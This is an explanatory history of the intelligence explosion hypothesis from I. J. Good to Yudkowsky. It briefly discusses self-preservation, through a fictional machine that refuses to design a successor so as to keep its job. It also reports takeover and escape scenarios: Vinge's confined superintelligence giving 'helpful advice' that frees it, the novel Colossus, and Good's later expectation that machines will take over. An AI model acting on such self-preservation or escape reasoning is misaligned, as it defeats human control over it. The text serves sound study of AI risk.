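# The intelligence explosion hypothesis from I. J. Good to Yudkowsky, and its place in popular accounts of the Singularity

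## What is an intelligence explosion, and what else is called the Singularity?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because each improved machine is better at making further improvements. The statistician I. J. Good described and named it in 1965, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), did much to develop the argument from the 1990s on. Many authors discuss it under the name "the Singularity", but others use that word for quite different claims about the future of technology.

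If a machine is better than any human engineer at designing machines, it can design a better machine than any human engineer could. Since human engineers designed the first machine, it can design one better than itself. Its successor will be a better designer still, and can design a better machine in turn. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out this step in *The Singularity*, with the proviso that each machine actually does what it is capable of.

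Loops of this kind already exist. Better computer chips power better chip-design tools, which engineers use to design better chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give that example and suggest that AI research may differ in how much of the work machines do. As AI systems replace people in more research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one. The paper defines an intelligence explosion by its pace, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, whereas Good emphasized the cause. Both matter. Progress that sped up only because companies spent more would involve no loop, and a loop whose gains shrank with every round would stall. An intelligence explosion therefore depends largely on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much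 additional intelligence results from using existing intelligence to improve intelligence.

This loop, in which a system improves its own ability to improve itself or its successors, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky uses the term "seed AI" for an AI that people build to understand and improve its own design. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop could run through a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It does not require a lone program rewriting its own code. Using more AI in the laboratory is not in itself evidence of such a loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term more broadly, to include cases in which people still do almost all the work and cases in which the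 gains quickly give out. By his definition, some recursive self-improvement is already happening, but we cannot infer from this whether an explosion will occur.

A "hard takeoff", or "FOOM", is a transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI that happens too fast for people to respond. An intelligence explosion could be slower than that, at least at the start. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI safety, notes that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. It also notes that a hard takeoff could happen without recursive self-improvement.

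An intelligence explosion would produce what Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Later writers call this "superintelligence". Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. He left open what such an intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than a single human brain in many fields. For example, he pointed out that one cannot have a conversation with the scientific community.

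Popular accounts of the Singularity, meaning articles, broadcasts, films and books for general readers, often also include mind uploading and life extension. Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Life extension is the use of medicine or technology to lengthen human life far beyond its present span.

Four people recur in this history. Good was a British statistician who had worked as a codebreaker in the Second World War. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, introduced the word to a much larger readership with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that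 was called the Singularity Institute for years.

### Three claims under one word

By 2007, people who talked about the Singularity were making at least three separate claims, often without noticing the difference. Yudkowsky sorted them in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), a short post on his institute's blog. For each school, he stated a core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

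He called one school "accelerating change" and named Kurzweil among its advocates. Its core claim is that human intuition about change is linear, so people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, whereas technological change feeds on itself and speeds up. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date new inventions, including AI, fairly precisely. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, Kurzweil says that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

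The "event horizon" school, which Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge, is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can't see. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, that technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from anything people know. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The argument is that predicting a superhuman mind's actions would require being at least as intelligent, just as predicting the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would require playing chess at its level. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote of a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

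The third school is the intelligence explosion itself, and Yudkowsky named Good and himself as its advocates. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In Yudkowsky's example, which doesn't involve AI, people with computer implants in their brains would probably use their increased intelligence to design the next generation of implants. The strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, much as a nuclear chain reaction runs away when each fission sets off, on average, more than one further fission. If each improvement triggers 0.9 of another, a single initial improvement leads to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in all, and the process dies away. At 1.1 the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the series stops it, which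 in Yudkowsky's account is the laws of physics. Progress would also run at the speed of transistors instead of human neurons.

Yudkowsky held that the core claims support one another. If technology accelerates, minds smarter than human ones will arrive sooner than intuition suggests. Those minds will then accelerate technology further and make a very strange world.

The strong claims, however, conflict with one another. His example is a forecast for 2099 made by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Before 2099, the extended curve passes the date at which AI becomes smarter than people. Anyone who extends it beyond that date is predicting what minds superior to their own will do, which is impossible under the strong event horizon claim. The forecast also conflicts with the strong intelligence explosion claim. Human engineers,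 thinking at human speed, produced the curve so far, and there is no reason to expect the same rate once far faster minds take over the work.

Yudkowsky gave no example for the remaining pair, unpredictability and a runaway loop, where the conflict looks milder. The two claims cannot both be true as stated, because saying that machine intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits is a forecast about superhuman minds. But a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves may still be confident that it will win, and general forecasts of that kind are compatible with anything short of absolute unpredictability.

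The scheme is more useful for classifying claims than people. In his 1993 essay, Vinge draws on all three schools: he uses the steady trend in computer hardware to estimate when superhuman intelligence will arrive, quotes Good on machines that design better machines, and expects familiar models of the world to fail afterwards. Yudkowsky objected to mixing the claims without recognizing that they differ, and called the result "Singularity paste".

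Yudkowsky complained even more about a fourth meaning, "apocalyptism". In his account, someone reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity, picks up none of the three theses, and concludes that a group of cranks expects some enormous, unspecified technological event, a sort of religion for geeks. He cited no actual article or reader, so the passage is not evidence of how often this happened. He refused to count such notions as schools because, he argued, a thesis needs premises and a conclusion. For example, an old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow, but no conclusion follows from that definition.

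### Loose, strict and moderate senses

Three years later, Chalmers drew a different distinction, between three senses of "singularity". The loose sense covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. It is close to Yudkowsky's paste and does not require a machine smarter than any person. The very strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The moderate sense is an intelligence explosion through Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Chalmers suggested that this is perhaps the core sense of the word, and he used it for the rest of his paper.

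The strict sense requires a second process, which Chalmers called a speed explosion. Suppose that a machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first successor takes two calendar years to build. Because it thinks twice as fast, it does two years' work in one calendar year, the next machine needs six months, and the one after that three. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches four years, so infinitely many generations fit within that time. After ten generations the machines are 1,024 times as fast as the original machine and about 2.6 times as intelligent, and all the remaining generations fall within the last day and a half.

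In principle, either speed or intelligence could explode without the other. Vinge illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight.

Hardly anyone defends the strict sense as a literal forecast. Chalmers conceded that physics forbids it, Kurzweil wrote that growth rates will stay finite, and Ord is not sure that anybody in the field believes a real quantity will reach infinity. Ord also shows that, even in a mathematical model, an explosion does not require any quantity to become infinite. Let A be the capability of AI systems, and let the rate at which A grows depend on A. If the rate is proportional to A, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to A raised to any fixed power above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. But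 if the rate is A times its logarithm, A eventually overtakes every exponential curve while remaining finite at every date.

Calling Good's mechanism the core sense is a judgement about which idea most deserves the word, and where the word came from is a separate question. Yudkowsky, though he belongs to Good's school, wrote that the event horizon thesis is the original meaning and that Vinge coined the term. The claim that Vinge coined it needs qualifying. His first piece in print on the Singularity appeared in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, but his own 1993 essay quotes a much earlier recollection by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam of a conversation with John von Neumann, the pioneer of computing, about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge himself, superhuman intelligence was "the essence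 of the Singularity", which puts the original meaning nearer to Good's idea than the label "event horizon" suggests.

Recent technical writing tends to distinguish between the terms or to avoid "singularity". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the singularity as a hypothetical end state, the intelligence explosion as the process leading to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism driving that process. AISafety.info reports that researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) no longer use "singularity" much.

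### Where mind uploading and life extension fit

Neither Yudkowsky's three schools nor Chalmers's three senses include mind uploading or life extension as a defining part. Good's loop could run its full course, producing an intelligence explosion, in a world where everybody still dies at about eighty and nobody's mind is uploaded. People could also live to three hundred and keep running copies of themselves on computers without an intelligence explosion, if research went no faster than it does today.

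The connections are causal, and uploading and an intelligence explosion could each help bring about the other. Chalmers thinks human-level AI might come about through brain emulation, which is the simulation of a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves. He doubts that emulation alone would lead any further, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Emulations running on fast hardware or in large clusters might speed up the search for something better, and researchers might learn useful things from them, but going beyond the human level would still require another method. Chalmers separately discusses whether an emulated person would be conscious, or would be the same person as before. The answers don't affect the loop of machines designing better machines, because they don't change how well an emulation can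 design them.

Uploading might also follow an explosion. Chalmers discusses it again when he asks what place people could have in a world of far more intelligent machines and whether a person's identity could survive a move to new hardware.

Enhancing living brains is different from uploading, and it could set off the loop, as in Yudkowsky's example of the implants. Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Chalmers agreed that enhanced people might begin an explosion, but he expected the limits of biological tissue to make them its first stage at best.

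Life extension is less closely related to an intelligence explosion. It would do little to bring one about, since an engineer who lives twice as long does not thereby become a better designer of minds. It could plausibly result from one, however. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases among the potential benefits of an explosion, and Kurzweil promises in the first pages of his book that people will be able to live as long as they want. Medicine might also lengthen life a great deal without superintelligent machines.

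## What did I. J. Good argue, and how did he arrive at it?

Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in at least five publications between 1951 and 1970. The versions differ over how clever the first machine has to be, what it would cost and how it would keep improving. He wrote about the dangers as early as 1959, but only concluded in old age that the machines would probably be a disaster.

Good's original name was Isidore Jacob Gudak, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the war, and in the late 1950s he belonged to the Royal Naval Scientific Service. When his best-known paper appeared, he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. His main subject was Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree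 of belief in a claim and revises it as evidence comes in. He applied this method to religion too. According to an extract from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* on Gizmodo, Good did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, because no evidence could shift a probability of zero. He took a similar approach when writing about thinking machines, and included odds, dates and prices.

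### Parts of the idea before Good

In 1951 Turing warned that if a machine could think, "it might think more intelligently than we do". He added that people ought to feel "greatly humbled" even if they kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces the idea of artificial superintelligence back at least to this warning and Good's 1965 paper. Turing's warning, however, was not about machines that design other machines.

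The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch came closer in 1952, when he described a proposal by John von Neumann. A simple machine can only make machines simpler than itself, but above a certain complexity that limit disappears. A general-purpose computer, joined to an assembling machine and a device for duplicating its program, could collect parts from its surroundings and build a copy of itself. McCulloch added that, since such a machine could learn, it could also make other machines better adapted to their environment. This is nearly Good's loop, but a machine that is better adapted to its environment need not be a better designer, so McCulloch's version gives no reason for the process to speed up.

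In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, dealt with a different obstacle, that designers might be unable to build machines cleverer than themselves. He argued that people of quite average ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond the human intellect. Good knew the work of both men and cited other publications by each in his first long treatment of the subject.

Von Neumann's remark about an "essential singularity", at least as Vinge quotes it, is further from Good's argument because it doesn't mention machines designing other machines.

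Good gave more credit to novelists. In 1965 he called it "curious" that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and one of the objections he answered came from a story.

### The IBM lecture

Good dated his first statement of the idea to 1951. In a 1962 footnote, he referred readers to page 107 of his 1951 review, in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, of a survey of calculating machines by the physicist D. R. Hartree. The review covers numerical methods, the history of computing and Hartree's differential analyser, a mechanical device for solving equations. The footnote doesn't repeat what Good said on that page, but it also cites a lecture for IBM that contains the argument in full.

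He gave that lecture in December 1958, and IBM printed it the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Most of it is about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell squares from circles without detailed programming. Good was not very impressed with the results so far. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and Good listed the choice of a good name as the first of Rosenblatt's contributions. But the approach interested Good, and he expected that efficient thinking machines would eventually combine an ordinary computer, for the parts of thought that people had fully analysed, with partly random networks for the rest.

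Good also defined learning in the lecture. He said that an organization with an aim and a procedure for achieving it learns if it uses experience to change the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method it uses to change the procedure is also a procedure, which he called type II, and the organization may learn to improve that as well, "and so on". For example, a chess player who gives up a bad opening has improved a procedure, while one who finds a better way of studying lost games has improved a procedure of type II. This is close to recursive self-improvement, but Good did not connect it with the explosion. He used it to suggest what the successive layers of the brain's cortex might be doing.

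Good described the explosion in a single paragraph near the end of the lecture. He argued that once people have designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can put it to work designing a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", and people will hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem. He said the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

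Good then gave a reason to expect little warning. He thought that a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it was near a "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The premise about usefulness has not held up. Artificial neural networks far below human level were already useful in the 1990s for reading handwritten cheques. That removes one of his reasons for expecting a sudden change, but it doesn't affect the loop itself, which could still run quickly once machines did most of the designing.

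Good guessed that it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, to build a really useful artificial brain, which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1988. He was assuming that it could be done within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He saw the huge number of neurons in the brain as a reason for doubt. But he also thought that electronic parts might soon work a million times as fast as neurons, and that engineers could select designs intelligently, whereas natural evolution was "extremely wasteful and blind".

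### From a lizard to Newton

The lecture did not explain how anyone would build a good enough machine. Good proposed a way to do so in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which he published in 1962 in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology he edited.

Good began with the familiar remark that a computer will do only what people have programmed it to do. He thought this was becoming less convincing, because programs were already proving elementary theorems, sometimes in better ways than their programmers would have found. His example was the theorem that a triangle AOB with equal sides OA and OB also has equal angles at A and B. A common classroom proof adds a line to the figure, but the computer's proof compared the triangle with itself read backwards, as BOA. The matching sides are equal, so the two triangles are congruent and the angles at A and B are equal.

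Good's argument for how to build a machine as clever as Newton starts from evolution. A human baby, he wrote, is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million passed in human form, so more than 99.9 per cent of that time came before there were any people. He concluded that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". People who could do that could probably also build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense. For a small percentage more, they could build "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, teach it about its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

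Good's argument depends heavily on the claim that nearly all the cost comes before the level of an ordinary baby. A project that reaches that level would then already be close to genius, and close to a machine that can take over the designing. His evidence was how long each stage had taken in nature. This evidence is weak, for a reason he had himself given in 1959: if evolution is wasteful and blind, the time it spent on a stage is a poor guide to how hard that stage will be for engineers.

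Good expected such a machine to bring "an explosive development in science". In a footnote, he explained that "explosive" meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". If the fastest-moving science so far had doubled its results every ten years, for example, one that doubled them every year would qualify. The growth doesn't have to become infinite or continue forever, so Good's claim is consistent with all growth having limits, and it is much more modest than a claim about a "singularity" in the very strict sense that Chalmers distinguished.

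Good thought that medicine would make great advances every month and that human scientists might have to accept a secondary role. He also expected that eliminating disease would lead to overpopulation and that efficient robots would put people out of work, so the machines would need to make useful political and economic suggestions to compensate for problems caused by their own existence. The chapter does not mention mind uploading, and this is the closest it comes to discussing life extension. It treats longer lives as a side effect and as a problem that the machines would have to help solve.

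Some people doubted that machines could have motives, since they feel neither pleasure nor pain. Good answered that a homing missile already behaves as if it had a motive, and that machines might turn out to have feelings after all. He worried more about rivalry between machines. He wanted there to be only one of these "oracles" eventually, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines would presumably decide at a summit conference to merge into one, a possible route to world government. Good's tone is playful, but a much darker version appeared in 1966 in *Colossus*, a novel by Dennis Feltham Jones. Muehlhauser (2012), a year-by-year history of ideas about AI danger, describes the plot as an arms race between the two superpowers in which one of the computers improves itself enough to take control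 of the planet.

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that combined a little intelligence with an immense memory. Such machines would still transform scientific research and trading, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of their work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of an explosion would then lie with "specially bred men and women". Good thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling, and added that if there was one, it might last only until the specially bred geniuses worked on the problem. His idea was already general, since intelligence applied to producing more intelligence drives the explosion, and a population of unusually gifted people could supply the first round.

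Good mentioned that intelligence might have a ceiling because a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might become impossible to organize, just as some businesses and countries are too large to run well. This might explain why people are not much cleverer than they are, but he preferred other explanations, such as that a person with a much larger head would be top-heavy. A machine would not have that problem. An editorial note printed after the chapter suggested that some scientific problems may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to solve them. It added that in a few fields, human scientists might pick up clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. If so, an intelligence explosion would bring fast progress in some sciences and slow progress in others.

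### The 1965 paper

The famous version of the argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, dates from almost the same time. Good based the paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished revising it in May 1964. According to its contents list, only about four of its fifty or so pages cover the ultraintelligent machine and its value. Much of the rest is a theory of how brains store memories and meanings, which he thought people would need to understand better to design the machine.

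Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. From this he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

The definition requires a machine far cleverer than anybody at everything, whereas the 1962 explosion began with one roughly as clever as Newton. This makes the inference safer, because superior skill at design is now part of the definition, but it also makes the first machine harder to build. The definition does not by itself guarantee an explosion, because each machine must also improve enough on the one before. Good did not state the assumptions he was relying on, and Yudkowsky remarked half a century later that many people have questioned his "unquestionably".

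Good made his claim about the last invention on the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would therefore have to trust the machine's advice before they knew how to control it. In 1959 he had asked people to give machines the aim of serving human beings, which they could do in advance. The later condition can be met only if somebody has already done this or been lucky, since a machine that was not docile would have no reason to give honest advice about how to restrain it.

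He then replied to two objections. B. V. Bowden, a British scientist who had written about computers, had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine capable of only ordinary intellectual work would be uneconomical. But if people could build that machine, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He took Bowden's failure to consider this as evidence that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. Good gave no calculation for "double", and in 1962 he had put the extra cost of going from baby to Newton at a small percentage. Both figures are guesses, but even a much larger multiple would answer Bowden if the machine were as valuable as Good believed.

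The other objection came from the science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good thought this problem could be overcome even if machines can be egotistical, because the machine "could gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". He had given a similar answer in 1962, when he suggested letting a selfish machine become larger.

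This reply changes the mechanism from successor design to self-improvement. Before it, each machine designs a separate successor, and the process needs a series of machines willing to become obsolete. In the reply, one machine upgrades itself. Its wish to survive no longer stands in the way and may even help, since a machine that wants to keep its job has a motive to become better at it. The loop is otherwise the same, because every addition that makes the machine a better designer also helps it choose the next one. In Good's examples, the machine only gets bigger or acquires more equipment, and he did not describe it redesigning the way it thinks. He nevertheless treated successor design and self-improvement as interchangeable ways of producing an explosion.

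### The machine he had in mind

Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network. He estimated that the human cortex had about five billion neurons, each with about 20 to 80 branches for receiving signals and thousands of contacts with other neurons. He thought computers were likely to become perhaps a million times as fast as the brain, but the brain does an enormous number of things at once, so he concluded that the machine would need to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working together. He admitted that this was not certain, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may therefore use many of them to do a job that a few dependable components could manage.

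Connecting the artificial neurons was a practical problem, and Good proposed to do it by radio. Each neuron might have a tiny transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and more accurate tuning would make the connection stronger.

In Good's scheme, the machine would learn as a child does, through reward and punishment. Each connection would have one of a fixed series of strengths. When a connection contributed successfully to the machine's activity, it would have a small chance of moving up one step, and after a long period without use it would have a small chance of moving down one. Good kept the chances small because the connections would otherwise change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

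He also insisted that the machine must be good at ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. It would have to remember meanings and not just sentences. He reasoned that if people can express every proposition in 100 ways, a memory that linked sentences would need 10,000 links (100 × 100) to record one association between two propositions, while a memory that linked meanings would need one.

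The radio links have found no place in AI, but large neural networks that handle ordinary language are now at the centre of the field. Good was much less successful with dates. He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and his earlier guesses of 1978 and about 1972 to 1988 had been bolder still. All of these predictions were wrong, which shows that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build. They do not test his claim about what would happen after that, because nobody had built the machine.

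Good declined to predict how the later machines would be designed. Ultraintelligent machines would design them, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was confident that the machines would improve but did not claim to know how. This is a mild form of the event horizon thesis, and Good apparently saw no conflict between it and the intelligence explosion.

### What would it be worth?

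Because the first machine would be very expensive, Good tried to work out what people should be willing to pay for it. His unit was the "keynes", the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, which a published estimate had put at £100,000 million or more. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more. Good suggested a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anybody would raise more than a thousandth of a keynes to build it.

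In pounds, the figures are:

- one keynes: £100,000 million, or £10¹¹
- value of the machine, one megakeynes: £10¹¹ × 10⁶ = £10¹⁷
- money available, one millikeynes: £10¹¹ ÷ 10³ = £10⁸, or £100 million

The project breaks even when the chance of success multiplied by the value equals the cost, so the break-even chance is 10⁸ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. One transcription of the paper gives the chance as "108", which must be an error because no probability can be greater than 1. The transcriber left a note to check the superscript.

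The result leaves a lot of room for error. If the machine were worth only a thousandth of what Good supposed, a one-in-a-million chance of success would still justify the expense. But he warned in the middle of the calculation that the machine's value would be enormous "although the sign is uncertain". It might make the human race redundant. Suppose that a successful machine has three chances in four of being worth a megakeynes and one chance in four of doing equal harm. Its expected value is then half a megakeynes, and the break-even chance only doubles, to two in 1,000 million. If the good and bad outcomes are equally likely, the expected value is zero, and no chance of success justifies spending anything. Good's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether the machine is more likely to help people than to harm them, and hardly at all on its price or the difficulty of building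 it. He gave no figure for how likely it was to help or harm.

Good was also realistic about funding. Simulating every neuron in a brain at ten dollars each would cost about $100 billion. A millikeynes, about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, was less than a three-hundredth of that, but he joked that even this amount might be hard to obtain "without first building the machine!" In the meantime, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in close partnership, and he hoped their achievements by about 1980 would encourage large grants.

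### From survival to extinction

Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived, and repeated that an ultraintelligent machine would probably come within a few decades. He emphasized its dangers as well as its promise and suggested that people start an association to deal with the dangers. He still hoped that computers would help to prevent a war, and proposed a "press-button peace" in which they would support cooperation between countries. In 1962 he had left it to the American and Russian machines to make peace for themselves, but now he wanted people to prepare.

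The 1965 paper opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good was writing during the Cold War, and he meant this sincerely. He thought such machines might solve the problems created "by microbes and men" as well as those the machines themselves would create.

In 1998 Good wrote that he now suspected "extinction" should replace "survival" in his opening sentence, because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He made the remark in a short third-person account of his life, written to mark his Computer Pioneer Award from the IEEE Computer Society, an association of computing professionals. Barrat, an American documentary film-maker, later obtained a copy and quoted it in *Our Final Invention*.

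The note is short and contains no detailed argument, so it is better evidence of what Good had come to believe than of whether he was right. He did not withdraw the claim that machines would design better machines, but he had given up the hope that rival countries would bring such machines under common control, and with it his confidence that they would benefit the human race overall.

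## How did the argument reach Yudkowsky, and what did he add?

Yudkowsky came to the idea in the mid-1990s through Vinge, who had quoted Good's 1965 paper at length. Over the next two decades he added four ideas. He described a system that rewrites its own design, whereas Good had imagined machines that build successors or acquire more equipment. He defined intelligence as the power to bring about preferred outcomes, relative to the resources used. He identified the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the quantity to estimate. He also argued that an intelligence explosion will go well for people only if they design the first machine's goals with that in mind.

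### Between Good and Yudkowsky

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) put a loop much like Good's into equations, although it did not mention Good. Solomonoff was an American researcher who had worked since the 1950s on machines that learn from examples. One of his milestones for AI was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and he reported that two attempts to build one had failed. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had been unable to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had not found good rules of thumb for itself.

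The equations describe a later stage, when a machine can do the work of a human computer scientist. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on new machines. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Spending adds researchers, and adds more of them when computing is cheap. A larger community in turn makes the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that x doubles every four years if c stays at 1. Together the equations give dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2, and the squared term makes c reach infinity in a finite time for any positive R. If a year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, this takes about 11 years. With ten times the spending it takes about four and a half years,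 and with a tenth of the spending it takes only about 21.

Solomonoff took the infinite result as a sign that the equations break down near that date, and predicted instead that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. Even this prediction depended on the cost of computing continuing to fall exponentially, which had so far required one radically new technology after another.

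These equations don't require a machine smarter than a person. The community grows by adding machines, whereas in Good's loop each machine is a better designer than the last. Solomonoff came closer to Good in an afterthought. He suggested that making one machine n times larger would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, because the parts of a single machine can share information in full detail, while separate scientists have to talk to each other.

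The roboticist Hans Moravec mainly contributed hardware estimates. Vinge cited Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) for computers' steady improvement and for a forecast that they would match the brain's processing power within ten to forty years. The book also describes how a robot surgeon might copy a person's mind into a computer, but Vinge did not use that part.

Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. He thought Good had captured the runaway, but wrote that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed physically confining such machines or giving them strict rules, and examining their results before anyone used them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house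 by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoners, given some years of their own time, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. He also expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, so competitors would prefer machines without them.

In the house example, Vinge assumed that the confined mind wants to get out, and his only reason was the comparison with a human prisoner. Yudkowsky later offered another reason. Vinge's point about competition is less speculative and close to the reason Good gave in 1998 for expecting extinction.

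Vinge also described how the runaway might never start. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the largest computers of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Good's loop would stall in the same way if the next design were too hard for its designers. Vinge nevertheless said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

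Late in the essay, Vinge suggested that people might obtain immortality if everything went as well as possible, but he was uneasy about it even then. A mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. Anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would therefore have to keep growing, and might end up with little fellow feeling for the person they had been.

### From faster computers to seed AI

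By his own account, Yudkowsky was sixteen when a passage in a collection of Vinge's stories decided his career. His essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) begins with computer speed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he recalls that at seventeen he went around asking what would happen to the doubling of computer speeds every eighteen months once computers were doing the research. If each doubling takes eighteen months of the researchers' own time, it takes half as much calendar time as the one before, and the infinite series ends after 36 months. Chalmers later described this speed explosion, and Moravec published a model of the same kind in 1999.

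Around 2001 Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil a related question about a chart Kurzweil had drawn, which showed computers still improving at the historical rate after a $1,000 machine had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect backwards, because the trend depends on how fast the engineers think. He later made the same objection to forecasts for 2099. He adds that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

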